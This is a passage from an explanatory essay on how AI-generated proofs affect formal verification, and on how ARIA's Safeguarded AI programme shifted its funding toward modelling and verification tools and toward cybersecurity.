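AI systems now produce very large computer-checked proofs, so proving takes much less work than it did when the dispute began. Dickson had expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expected it to help with those too, for example by drafting world models or finding cases in which two versions of a specification disagree. AI can speed up this work, but a computer cannot check a model against the world the way it checks a proof against the rules of logic.

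Safeguarded AI, the largest programme based on these ideas, has changed course because of AI's progress. The UK research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to the programme, which Dalrymple led until Ammann took over. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because he expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and verification.

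ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it considered the need most urgent. The agency did not cite the difficulty of modelling physical systems, so the change does not settle the dispute. But the idea is easier to test in software, because engineers can describe a program and its permitted inputs more completely than they can describe a road or a hospital.

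In her 2026 plan for the programme, Ammann accepts part of the critics' argument. She writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to understand and check carefully. The programme is therefore also funding ways for people to find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases.

Making proofs easier to produce changes little for small finite designs, because model checkers already find the verdicts automatically. Checking the vacuum-cleaner robot's four requirements takes at most eight ordinary model-checking runs on a four-state machine. The robot's designers would spend far longer deciding what those requirements should be and finding out whether the sensor works.
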